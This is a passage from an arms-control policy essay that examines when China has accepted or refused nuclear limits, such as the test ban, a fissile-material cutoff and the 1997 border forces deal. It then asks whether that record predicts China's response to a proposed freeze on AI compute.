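France, Britain and the United States had suggested in May that the P5 discuss ways to detect tests of any size. Yeaw may have hurt that proposal in October with a presentation in New York that several diplomats found confrontational. The American announcement of the event called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The two sentences on nuclear weapons in the Shenzhen declaration don't mention testing.

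Visits could still help. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive material in its chamber that ordinary explosives don't, so inspectors who reached the right tunnel at Lop Nor might find out what happened there in 2020. But China would have to let them in voluntarily, and doing so would show a rival the inside of a site it has kept private for decades. If it refused, people could conclude little, because a secretive government would refuse whether or not it had conducted a nuclear test.

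## The proposed ban on making fissile material for weapons

Unlike the test ban, a fissile material cutoff treaty would eventually limit how many warheads China can build, because every warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Of the three nuclear limits, it is the closest in form to a limit on AI chips, because China would have to stop making an essential input while its rivals held far more of it.

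### A ban that leaves old stocks alone

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to around 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium comes from reactors, where the more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Reprocessing plants then chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. A cutoff treaty would ban both routes for weapons, and inspectors would check that civilian plants weren't making material for bombs.

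The version of the treaty that most supporters want would ban only new production and let countries keep their existing stocks. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so the American lead in weapons plutonium would be permanent unless the United States chose to give up some of its stock.

In September 2025, Japan's foreign minister told a meeting of supporters that the treaty would place "a quantitative cap on nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations' *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting*. But each country's existing stock would set its cap. China's would be roughly 1,000 warheads and the American one many times higher, although neither number would appear in the treaty.

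Pakistan has complained for years that the treaty would leave existing stocks in place. In 2022 its delegation told the UN that the treaty would "freeze existing unequal and large nuclear arsenals and fissile material stocks", according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). Pakistan wants negotiators to deal with existing stocks as well. A United Nations transcript from 2025 shows another delegation making the same demand while voting to keep the treaty on the agenda.

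China could make this complaint too, but it doesn't. Hui Zhang, who studies China's nuclear programme at Harvard University, writes in the workshop slides *China and FM(C)T* (2016) that Beijing wants the ban to cover future production but not past stocks. If China mainly objected to being locked into a smaller stock, one would expect it to side with Pakistan. But a treaty that covered stocks would require China to declare how much material it has, which it has never done. Beijing may prefer keeping a smaller stock to revealing its size. Or it may not expect the treaty to happen, in which case it has little reason to fight over the terms.

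### Thirty years of support in principle

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a non-discriminatory and verifiable ban on making fissile material for weapons. The resolution passed without a vote, so China at least went along with it. In October 1994 the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, and the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, issued a joint statement in favour of the "earliest possible achievement" of a treaty. China then supported the mandate for negotiations that the Conference on Disarmament adopted in March 1995. The mandate, drafted by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon, left the dispute over existing stocks to the negotiators.

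In those same years China was slowing the test ban talks so it could finish its tests. It had no such reason to delay the cutoff, because it had apparently stopped making weapons material several years earlier.

The Conference works by consensus and didn't agree on a negotiating committee until August 1998. Zhang (2002) writes in *FMCT and PAROS* that the talks soon ended because members couldn't agree to renew the committee's mandate.

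In its 2000 defence white paper, China set a condition that the Conference give "equal attention" to fissile material, nuclear disarmament and the prevention of an arms race in outer space. The United States was planning missile defences and didn't want to negotiate about space weapons, so the condition helped keep the Conference deadlocked. China dropped it in 2003, Zhang writes, but in 2004 the United States blocked a restart by proposing a treaty without verification.

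China's response to the 2004 proposal is some evidence against the view that it signs limits in order to evade them. A ban without verification would have suited a government planning to cheat, but China kept asking for a verifiable treaty. It may have done so because it distrusted the United States, whose compliance would also have gone unchecked under an unverified treaty.

China wants light checks at its former military plants and protection against abuse of challenge inspections. The old plutonium sites at Jiuquan and Guangyuan also turned plutonium and uranium into metal, made weapon components and assembled warheads. Inspectors who took samples there might learn the chemical composition of the material, which is sensitive. As in the warhead talks, China has secrets to protect that have little to do with the size of its share.

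In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China supports a "multilateral, nondiscriminatory, and internationally verifiable" treaty, as quoted in Hiroshima Prefecture's annual review of nuclear disarmament (2026). China calls the Conference on Disarmament "the only appropriate forum", asks for "universal participation of all key stakeholders", and wants the Conference to agree first on "a comprehensive and balanced program of work". Zhang had suggested that an earlier version of this last phrase could bring space weapons back into the talks, so China may not have completely stopped linking them to the treaty.

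These terms make a treaty unlikely any time soon. Pakistan can block talks in the Conference, and did so in 2020 and 2022. At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Mexico wanted to keep open the option of using other forums, and the United States agreed that a cutoff shouldn't depend on the Conference. Countries had saved the test ban in 1996 by bypassing the Conference and taking it to the General Assembly.

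In *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (2021), Ford and Thomas Countryman go further and accuse Beijing of working with Pakistan for many years to prevent negotiations, though they give no details. Countryman held the same State Department job under President Obama that Ford held under Trump. As with the test ban, China has a respectable reason for wanting India included, since outside experts say India is still making both plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. But whether or not Beijing encouraged Pakistan, it benefits from Pakistan's veto, because it can support the treaty without having to join it.

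### The votes at the United Nations

China's votes in the General Assembly appear to show it moving clearly from support to opposition. The table lists votes on the treaty and on a broader disarmament text that Japan sponsors. "Committee" means the vote was in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year | What countries voted on | For, against, abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
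| 2020 | Keeping the treaty on the agenda | 184, 1, 4 | For (by elimination) |
| 2021 (committee) | Japan's broader text | 152, 4, 30 | Against |
| 2022 | Starting talks at once and declaring moratoria on production | 171, 3, 8 | Against |
| 2025 | Keeping the treaty on the agenda | 166, 2, 9 | Abstained |
| 2025 | Japan's broader text | 147, 5, 26 | Against |
| 2026 (committee) | Japan's broader text | 150, 7, 25 | Against |

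Hiroshima for Peace's *FMCT* lists one country voting against and four abstaining in the 2020 vote, and China isn't among them. That vote only put the treaty on the next year's agenda. The 2022 resolution was more demanding because it also asked countries to declare a moratorium on production. Only China, Iran and Pakistan opposed it. The Assembly last passed a full resolution in 2023.

The fair comparison is between the 2020 and 2025 votes, which were on the same procedural question. China moved from support to abstention, which is less favorable but well short of opposition. Russia and the United States also became less supportive and abstained in 2025, although the United States had joined a statement about two months earlier urging the Conference to start negotiations immediately. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee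 2025* (2025) gives a nearly identical result for the committee stage, 167 to 2 with 8 abstentions.

China's votes on Japan's nuclear abolition resolution are poor evidence of its position on fissile material, because a government could oppose the resolution for any number of reasons. The 2021 version called for cutoff talks to begin immediately, but delegates also voted separately on 18 of its other and related provisions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee (Disarmament and International Security)*. In December 2025, China voted against the resolution along with Russia, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that China voted against the latest version in October 2026.

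The 2022 vote is therefore the most informative, and it suggests that China's objection is to the moratorium. That August, at the NPT review conference, Japan and others had asked the nuclear-armed states without a moratorium to declare one. The first draft of the final document included the request, but the second revision dropped it because China opposed it. Pakistan isn't a member of the NPT, so China couldn't rely on Pakistan's veto there and had to object itself.

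### Closed plants and no promise

China's conduct has been more restrained than its diplomacy. Its enrichment plant at Lanzhou stopped making uranium for weapons in 1979, and the one at Heping stopped in 1987. Sources differ slightly on when plutonium production ended. Zhang says both production reactors closed in 1987, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials believes that the Jiuquan reactor shut down in 1984 and that the Guangyuan reactor probably stopped making plutonium by 1989.

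Zhang explains the halt by how Chinese leaders' fear of war changed over time. The Korean War and American nuclear threats led China to build its first plants in the 1950s. In 1964, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and the war in Vietnam grew, it began a second set of plants as a backup. Border fighting with the Soviet Union in the late 1960s led it to rush to build a third. Deng Xiaoping later judged that no large world war would come within twenty years, and his government converted military plants to civilian work. It abandoned several plants still under construction, including an underground plutonium complex at Fuling begun in 1967.

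Zhang calls the result a "de facto moratorium". No treaty required it, and nobody paid China for it. The moratorium left China far behind the United States and the Soviet Union when its plants could have narrowed the gap. But China had already made much more material than it was using. Even after years of rapid growth, its 2026 arsenal needs no more material than that stock contained. Stopping in the 1980s therefore sacrificed little militarily and saved money.

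China is the only P5 state that has never declared a halt to production. Its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament said a moratorium "is not the fundamental path" to solving the problem, because one administration can arbitrarily repudiate what its predecessor promised. Governments do break such promises, and the ambassador was presumably thinking of the Trump administration. But a moratorium is also easier to declare because it is easy to withdraw. China has kept a declared moratorium on nuclear tests since 1996, so it can't object to moratoria in general.

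China also has few other uses for highly enriched uranium that might complicate a promise not to make it for weapons. Its submarines run on low-enriched uranium, and by 2016 it had converted or closed most of the research reactors that once needed highly enriched fuel.

Zhang thinks American missile defence and space weapons matter more. They could neutralise China's deterrent and leave the United States freer to act against it, including over Taiwan. Suppose 50 Chinese warheads survived a first strike and American interceptors could stop 40 of them. If the interceptors improved enough to stop 60, China would need 70 surviving warheads to get the same 10 through, and more warheads require more plutonium. China can't predict how good the defences will become, so under a moratorium it would have to stop production without knowing how much material it will need.

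On this account, China would become more willing to accept a cutoff if the United States limited its missile defences, as it did until 2002 under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The history partly supports this. China endorsed a cutoff while the treaty was in force, then added the space linkage as American missile defence plans took shape. But it dropped the linkage in 2003, a year after the United States left the treaty, so missile defence can't explain every change in its position.

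### The fast reactors at Xiapu

China has been building plants that could let it resume making fissile material for weapons. The most important are two reactors called CFR-600s, on an island in Fujian province. They are fast reactors, which use faster-moving neutrons than ordinary power reactors and can produce more plutonium than they consume. China began building the first in 2017 and the second in 2020, and presents both as civilian power plants.

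A blanket of natural or depleted uranium surrounds the core of each reactor. Neutrons that escape the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium-239. If operators remove the blanket early, the plutonium contains very little plutonium-240, an isotope that complicates weapon design. The reactor can therefore produce plutonium well suited to weapons while generating electricity.

*China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimates the output of one CFR-600 at 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. The upper figure is half the 330 kilograms that a French reactor with twice the power was designed to make. The lower figure comes from an expert who scaled up from a smaller Japanese reactor. Blending the blanket plutonium with a lower grade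 could raise the total to 230 to 290 kilograms.

If China's 2.9 tonnes of plutonium is enough for about 1,000 warheads, each warhead uses around 3 kilograms. At that rate, and without blending, one CFR-600 could supply about 50 warheads a year. Two of them running at full power for ten years would roughly double China's plutonium stock and reduce the ratio of American to Chinese plutonium from 13:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Matching the American stock would take them more than a century, so parity is out of reach with these reactors even without a cutoff. A cutoff would, however, prevent China from going much beyond 1,000 warheads.

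#### What the reactors are for

For several years, the Pentagon has linked the reactors to China's build-up. In its 2025 report, it expected them to "reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium" once they were running. China had planned to bring the first reactor online in 2023, but the Pentagon believed that it was probably still being tested and that the second wasn't finished. Albright and colleagues found satellite images of cooling water leaving the first reactor in 2024 and 2025, which could mean that it was operating or that engineers were testing the cooling system.

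Vipin Narang, a US official, claimed that Russia, which supplies the reactors' enriched uranium fuel, was "literally" fuelling China's nuclear weapons programme. Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and a co-author called this misleading. Chinese engineers have planned fast reactors since the 1960s, and Russia began helping them in 1992. The two countries negotiated the fuel supply in 1999, nearly 20 years before US intelligence found the new missile silos. Their contracts ban military use, and they made little effort to hide the deals. Rust and the co-author add that fast reactors are complicated and that China has more efficient ways to make weapons material.

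The chronology is good evidence that China didn't start the programme to supply its current build-up, but it can't show what China will do with the blankets once it has them. Albright and colleagues dispute the point about efficiency, because producing the plutonium would add little to the cost of generating electricity. They also note that the 2018 agreement refers only to the first reactor, and that Russia, which depends heavily on Chinese trade, would have to enforce it. They doubt that Russia would confront China about a diversion, or even find out about one.

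Ford and Countryman conceded in 2021 that there was no evidence China intended to divert the plutonium, but they worried that it could. They estimated that the two reactors could yield 1,440 kilograms, about half of what China is thought to hold already.

China has made this harder to judge by filing no declarations of its civilian plutonium with the International Atomic Energy Agency for 2017 to 2023. It used to file them every year, and the last figure, for the end of 2016, was 40.9 kilograms. That was enough for perhaps only 14 warheads, but China was planning much larger reprocessing plants. Rust and the co-author agree that the missing declarations deserve scrutiny, though they think China's attitude to openness in general may have changed.

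China could also make plutonium by restarting the old military reactor at Guangyuan, which could produce 160 to 200 kilograms a year. Albright and colleagues see signs of maintenance there. They also see heat in satellite images, which might come from recent operation or just from the old graphite in the reactor. Most experts still think that China isn't currently making weapons material, but they base this on outside observation of plants that nobody inspects.

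Enriching uranium would probably be quicker. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 200 of them. Zhang estimates that one commercial plant near Emeishan has a capacity of about 800,000 units a year. If China reconfigured that plant to make weapon-grade uranium, it could in principle produce around 4 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of the country's estimated military stock. The plant would then have to stop supplying power stations, and warheads that rely on uranium alone tend to be heavier than those with plutonium. Still, China could resume making fissile material for weapons without the reactors at Xiapu.

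### A proposal from France

On 27 April 2026 the French foreign minister told the NPT review conference in New York that the P5 should discuss "a moratorium on the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons". France, which was chairing the P5's regular consultations, listed the moratorium alongside strategic risks, the test ban and a new security framework. The other four members already have moratoria, so the proposal was in effect a request to China.

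Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. The P5 met in New York in the week of 5 October. Arms Control Today reported that none of the five governments had publicly described what they discussed, so it isn't clear whether the moratorium came up or what China said. The Shenzhen declaration, six weeks later, doesn't mention fissile material.

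France proposed talks among the P5, a format China has long preferred to three-way talks. The talks would have covered a moratorium, which requires no inspectors or declaration of stocks. If China's worries were mainly about secrecy, it could easily have accepted one. Its opposition in 2022 to even a general request for a moratorium suggests that it wants to keep the option of producing more fissile material.

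### Enough for which arsenal?

China stopped making fissile material for weapons when it had enough, and it kept the right to start again. For more than three decades afterwards, its stock was a fraction of the American and Russian stocks, which is strong evidence that it can tolerate de facto inferiority in an important input. It has never agreed to make that inferiority permanent, although for most of that period it would have given up almost nothing by agreeing.

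How much fissile material China considered enough has depended on the size of the arsenal its leaders wanted at the time. In the 1980s they expected peace and wanted a small arsenal. China now has about 620 warheads and is approaching the limit of what its old material can supply. That limit could be about 800 to 1,200 warheads, given the uncertainty in the plutonium estimate, and the Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. Albright and colleagues think China will probably need a new source of plutonium if it wants more than that.

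If China plans to stop near 1,000 warheads, it would still give up little by declaring a moratorium, and doing so would greatly calm fears about the reactors at Xiapu. If it plans to reach 1,500, it would need about 1.5 tonnes more plutonium, or some five years of output from both reactors. China doesn't have to choose yet. If it declared a moratorium in the next few years, before the old stock runs short, it would be giving up plutonium production it might really want, which is a much larger concession than it would have been in the 1990s.

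## When China accepted limits, and what it expected without them

China seems to judge limits on plutonium by the arsenal it expects to want later. If it judges every limit this way, we would expect it to accept a freeze when it expects to stand still or slip back, and to refuse one when it expects to gain. McGuire's forecast about AI depends on the same idea.

### A rule for accepting a freeze

Let r be the weaker country's holdings divided by the stronger country's. Today's ratio is r0, and rT is the ratio the weaker country expects at some later date if nobody signs anything. V(r) is the value it puts on having a ratio of r. Finally, s stands for the costs and dangers that a deal would spare it, such as an expensive arms race or an accidental war. The weaker country prefers a freeze at today's ratio if

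V(r0) + s > V(rT)

Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, puts China's arsenal at an estimated 600 warheads now and expects 1,000 by 2030. Relative to about 5,000 American warheads, that would raise the ratio from 0.12 to 0.20, or from 0.16 to 0.27 if retired American warheads are excluded. If each hundredth of the first ratio is worth one point to Beijing, a freeze gives it 12 points and no deal gives it 20. Beijing would then prefer a freeze only if s were worth more than 8 points, or two thirds of the value of China's whole present position.

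V doesn't have to be a straight line, though. A government that only wants to be able to retaliate might see hardly any difference between 0.12 and 0.20, and would accept a freeze for a small s. China seems to see a larger difference. Peach reports that in unofficial talks with American experts in July 2025, Chinese participants said the existing arsenal was currently perceived as too small even for minimum deterrence. If so, the next 400 warheads are worth a lot to Beijing.

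Doing the same calculation for compute requires hypothetical paths, because nobody knows how the ratio will change. Suppose China has 0.10 times as much compute as the United States today, and will have 0.20 times as much if it starts to catch up or 0.05 if the gap widens. On the straight-line scale, a freeze at today's ratio is worth 10 points. If Beijing expects the ratio to reach 0.20 without a deal, it would sign only if s were more than 10. If it expects 0.05, it would sign even if s were zero, and it could also tolerate 5 points' worth of unwelcome inspections, which the rule otherwise leaves out.

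Beijing would probably be unsure which path it was on. If it puts its chance of catching up at p, having no deal is worth 20p + 5(1 − p) points. With s at zero, the freeze is worth 10 points, so China should prefer it only if p is below one in three. If s is 3 points, the threshold rises to 53 percent. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably disagree about the same quota solely because they disagreed about Huawei's prospects.

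### What a paused leader keeps

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower. Gan finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

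Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is advancing by about 17 units a month, 13 of them from diffusion. The gap stays at 100 while the leader moves at the same speed. If the leader halts, the follower takes about twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. About 31 units remain after six months. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial progress from diffusion divided by the progress from the follower's own research. In this example δ is about 13 percent and u is about 3.9.

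Gan takes the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and works backwards from them to calculate that the follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from diffusion. That share is an output of the model, and nobody has measured it. Gan treats leader and follower as generic roles, so the paper doesn't estimate the gap between the United States and China.

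In the model, a mutual pause stops a country in China's position from closing the gap, but a follower that depends heavily on copying might not have overtaken the leader soon anyway. The leader has a strong reason to keep the follower's compute small. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

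Compute also keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret breakout gets faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. In the main example, the two countries can sustain an agreement only until month 18.9, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than cooperation is worth to them. A cap on compute itself would presumably slow the fall in catch-up time.

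Gan's bargaining game assumes that a country ends up with the same share of control over the future whether it pauses or races, so it leaves out what China would probably worry about most, which is ending up with a smaller share. In the acceptance rule, this assumption makes V(r0) and V(rT) equal, and the whole gain from pausing comes from s. Pausing is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1.0. Of the difference, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from cheaper development.

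The worry is fairly easy to add back to Gan's example. There, a country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by 1 plus 4 times its share of control, minus its costs. A pause gives a 90 percent chance and costs of 0.2, while a race gives a 60 percent chance and costs of 0.8. A follower whose share the pause fixed at 10 percent would get 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.2, or 1.06. It would do better by racing only if it expected to win more than about 53 percent of control. But if it thought the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent either way, it would need only about 27 percent.

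Gan picked these values for illustration, so the percentages mean little by themselves, but they show how much the share the weaker side would accept depends on whether it believes in the danger. A Chinese leadership that took AI catastrophe seriously could rationally accept a much worse share than one that thought the risk was an American talking point.

Gan's monitoring costs also cover only resources, and leave out the harm of revealing secrets to a rival.

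### Zhou Enlai's objection in 1963

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, about a year away from its first bomb, refused to join.

In September 1963, Premier Zhou Enlai told visitors from Kenya why China opposed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963), he says the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because "they have already gotten the essential data". He adds that they could still test underground, build more weapons and stockpile them, while peace-loving countries that signed would bind their own hands and feet. He was objecting that an equal rule would have unequal effects, an argument applied decades later to AI chips. The argument is a good one, but it also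 describes fairly well what China did in 1996, when it finished its own last tests and then signed a ban.

China made a counter-proposal, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. All countries would give up nuclear weapons completely. As early steps, they would end all nuclear tests and create a nuclear-free zone covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Taken literally, the proposal would have ended China's own programme, but China could be confident that the nuclear powers would refuse.

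After its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964, China again called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud. In a government statement (Wilson Center, 1964), it said the treaty's purpose was to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

The acceptance rule fits this case well. China's ratio was zero and it expected to have a bomb soon, so a freeze would have taken away almost everything it hoped for. Fear of inspectors can't explain the refusal, because the treaty provided for none. But nuclear strength wasn't the only issue. A CIA survey of propaganda (1963) shows Moscow citing the treaty as proof that its policy of coexistence with the West was right, while Beijing accused Moscow of betraying other socialist countries. China might have attacked almost any treaty the Soviet Union signed with Washington that year.

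### The offer of 1982

In a speech in New York on 11 June 1982, the Chinese foreign minister, Huang Hua, said that the side ahead in an arms race tries to freeze the status quo, while the side behind tries to change it and catch up (United Nations, 1982). This is close to the acceptance rule. Huang was talking about the United States and the Soviet Union, but his description could also apply to China.

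He then proposed that the two superpowers stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut all types of them by half. If they did, China would join the other nuclear states in ending development and production, and then in reducing their arsenals "according to an agreed scale and procedure". He also called for strict international verification, with sanctions for violations. According to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, this was the first concrete package on nuclear disarmament that China had proposed.

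China was offering to stop production once the superpowers had halved their arsenals, which would still have left each of them with about 50 times as many warheads as China. Another speaker that day put the two arsenals at around 50,000 warheads in total, so each superpower would have kept roughly 12,500, against perhaps 250 for China. China would have accepted that ratio at least until the later cuts, whereas today it won't discuss stopping at 6 to 1.

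It's hard to know how seriously to take this offer. Before the session, the CIA's *China at the UN* predicted that Beijing would use its independent position on arms control to distinguish itself from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an archive's summary of a Cold War assessment, says that China wanted respectability but still aimed to be free to expand its arsenal. An offer that depends on both superpowers disarming first is a way to gain respectability while giving up little. But Huang also said China had neither the resources nor the need for an arms race, and its small arsenal in the following decades suggests he meant that part.

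In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and they were negotiating deep cuts in strategic weapons. According to a Defense Intelligence Agency report from this period, Beijing applauded the trend but now called a 50 percent cut a step forward and wanted a "drastic reduction". In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow announced large cuts outside any treaty, and China replied that it would join only when their arsenals had come down to its own level. Over ten years, China's condition for joining had gone from superpower cuts of half to cuts of nearly everything.

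The obvious reading is that China never intended to keep its side of the bargain, but it may instead have no longer had any reason to. The two largest arsenals were shrinking without its participation, so its ratio to them was improving without any concession on its part, and under the acceptance rule a country in that position should decline to sign. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* quotes the Hudson Institute's Richard Weitz, who calls this sort of policy "free-riding at the world's expense". The two readings are fairly similar, and on either one, an offer that China makes when the other side seems unlikely to accept is a poor guide to what it would sign.

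Even so, SIPRI (2010) finds that China's declared principles on nuclear disarmament have changed little since the 1960s.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

In 1963, China denounced a nuclear monopoly that excluded it. In 1992, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which maintains a slightly larger monopoly by allowing only five countries, including China, to have nuclear weapons.

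The Non-Proliferation Treaty locks its non-nuclear members into an inferior position, but not China, which it recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state. Those members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, which is meant to stop Japan or South Korea from catching up with China and so has some value to Beijing. Article VI obliges China to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *China*, it is not doing so.

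China also accepted only light inspections. The Ban Monitor lists its agreement as a "voluntary offer", under which China chooses the civilian plants that international inspectors may visit. Countries without nuclear weapons have to open all their nuclear material to inspection. China later accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors somewhat more information and access. The Arms Control Association dates the protocol's entry into force to 2002, and the Ban Monitor classes China's version as partial.

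China's relative strength probably had little to do with the decision. Garrett and Glaser (1995) cite the decision in *Chinese Perspectives on Nuclear Arms Control* as evidence that discussions between Chinese and American arms control specialists had changed thinking in Beijing. They thought a stronger community of these specialists could move China towards more military openness in Asia, but China did not become more open about its nuclear weapons.

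### The border agreement of 1997

In April 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit the troops and heavy weapons they kept near their shared borders. China and the Soviet Union had stationed enormous forces along the frontier after the fighting of 1969. The agreement treated China as one side and the four former Soviet republics as the other, and it provided for data exchanges and inspections.

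China's 1997 agreement with Russia to limit forces near their border is the clearest example of China accepting numerical limits on its own forces in a deal with a major military rival. The limits applied to both sides, so China wasn't promising to stay behind. Russia's army was in terrible shape at the time and China's economy was growing fast, so China could have expected the local balance to move in its favour. If China refused every limit while it was rising, it should have waited instead of signing.

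The acceptance rule can account for this only through V and s. China had little use for a bigger army in Xinjiang or Manchuria, so extra troops facing Siberia would have added very little to V. A quiet northern border let it concentrate on Taiwan and the coast, which made s large. Land forces are also much easier to open to visitors than missiles that survive by hiding. The agreement shows that Beijing doesn't object to ceilings and inspectors on principle, but it is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons.

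### Four explanations against seven cases

China may refuse limits for any of four reasons. It may object to the ratio it would be left with, to formally promising to stay behind at any ratio, or to inspection. Or it may refuse a freeze only while it expects to gain ground, as the acceptance rule suggests when s is small.

| Case | The number | A formal freeze | Inspection | A freeze while rising |
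|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963: refused | Fits | Fits | Against: no inspectors | Fits: a bomb was a year away |
| Disarmament offer, 1982: made, then made stricter | Against, if sincere: about 50 to 1 | Against, if sincere | Against, if sincere: offered strict verification | Fits loosely: the ratio began improving anyway |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992: joined | No test: no limit on China | No test | Fits loosely: China chose the sites | No test |
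| Test ban, 1996: signed, not ratified | Against: 23 to 1 in tests | Mixed: signed, but not fully bound | Mixed: resisted inspections, then accepted them | Fits if China had the designs it needed |
| Border forces, 1997: accepted | Fits: limits on both sides | No test: no promise to stay behind | Against, for ordinary forces | Against: Russia was getting weaker |
| Weapons material: production stopped, no declared halt | Against: accepts larger foreign stocks | Fits | Against: a moratorium needs no inspectors | Fits recent years, not the 1990s |
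| Three-way talks since 2019: refused | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The size of the numerical gap doesn't explain well which limits China accepts. China signed the nuclear test ban and supports a treaty to cut off the production of fissile material for weapons, although both preserve bigger gaps than a warhead freeze would. Savelyev (2020) adds in *China and Nuclear Arms Control* that when Beijing tells the United States and Russia to come down to its level, it doesn't say what that level is, or whether it means all nuclear weapons or only strategic ones. Savelyev calculates that the American and Russian cuts would have been 65 to 75 percent if only strategic weapons counted, and at least 90 percent if all nuclear weapons did. If Beijing cared mainly about the number, it would presumably have specified one.

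Savelyev thinks China would object even to a treaty that required no Chinese reductions, because it would have to disclose its forces and accept inspections. American-Soviet agreements eventually obliged each side to give the other the coordinates of every missile silo, report changes and admit inspectors. China would have to open the tunnels where it is thought to hide mobile missiles. This is probably the best explanation of China's position on warhead talks, but it can't explain why China rejected the 1963 treaty or why it won't declare a halt to making weapons material, since neither would have brought inspectors into the country.

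The cases don't show which of the last two explanations is right, that China objects to formal freezes in general or that it objects to them only while it is rising. Both predict a refusal whenever China is gaining ground, which covers 1963 and everything since 2019. Their predictions differ only when China expects to stand still or fall back, and the evidence there is mixed. In the 1990s China had closed its weapons-material plants and had no visible plan to reopen them, but still wouldn't promise to keep them shut, which suggests that it dislikes the promise itself. But in 1996 it did promise to stop testing, when its scientists feared that American technology was pulling further ahead. That suggests China will accept a freeze when the alternative is worse, although it has avoided a full legal obligation to keep that promise for thirty years.

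The table also leaves out a simpler explanation. China may just have been in a more cooperative period when it accepted all three agreements, between 1992 and 1997, and the trend in relative strength may have had little to do with it. In those years its leaders were trying to recover from the isolation that followed the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, wanted foreign trade and expected a long peace. Seven cases, three of them from the same five years, are too few to rule this explanation out.

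China's response to a firm offer to freeze warheads, made when Beijing believed it was losing ground, would help distinguish between the explanations, but nobody seems to have made such an offer. China was poor and far behind for most of the Cold War, but the superpowers were negotiating with each other and didn't much care whether China signed. By the time Washington wanted a Chinese signature, China was expanding its arsenal quickly.

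## Whether the nuclear cases carry over to AI compute

China might be offered a freeze on AI compute while it is falling behind, which has never happened with warheads. The American share of new computing power was growing in 2026, so a freeze at today's ratio could be better for Beijing than no deal. The nuclear record helps predict China's answer only if its leaders think about chips roughly as they think about warheads, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

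### How much compute is enough?

A country that can reliably land a few nuclear warheads on an attacker's cities gets most of the protection that nuclear weapons offer. Its rival can have ten times as many and still not dare to strike, which is why China could accept a small arsenal for decades. Nobody has found a similar point at which more compute stops being useful. Extra chips let a country train stronger models, run them for more customers and test more research ideas.

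This changes the arithmetic of a freeze. Suppose again that China has a tenth of American compute, and that without a deal it will either climb to a fifth or slip to a twentieth. If a deal brings no other benefits, Beijing's choice depends on how the value of compute grows:

| How compute pays | When China prefers a freeze at a tenth |
|---|---|
| A modest level is enough (no worse than 15 to 1 behind) | Whenever it sees any risk of slipping |
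| Each doubling is worth the same | If its chance of climbing is below 50 percent |
| Each extra chip is worth the same | If its chance of climbing is below 33 percent |
| Only getting within 7 to 1 of the United States counts | Never, if it has any chance of climbing |

A modest nuclear arsenal can be enough for deterrence, but compute probably has no equivalent level. When a country is running models, each extra chip is worth roughly the same, because twice as many chips can serve about twice as many customers. In training, developers usually have to multiply their compute to get each further improvement, so it makes more sense to count doublings than individual chips.

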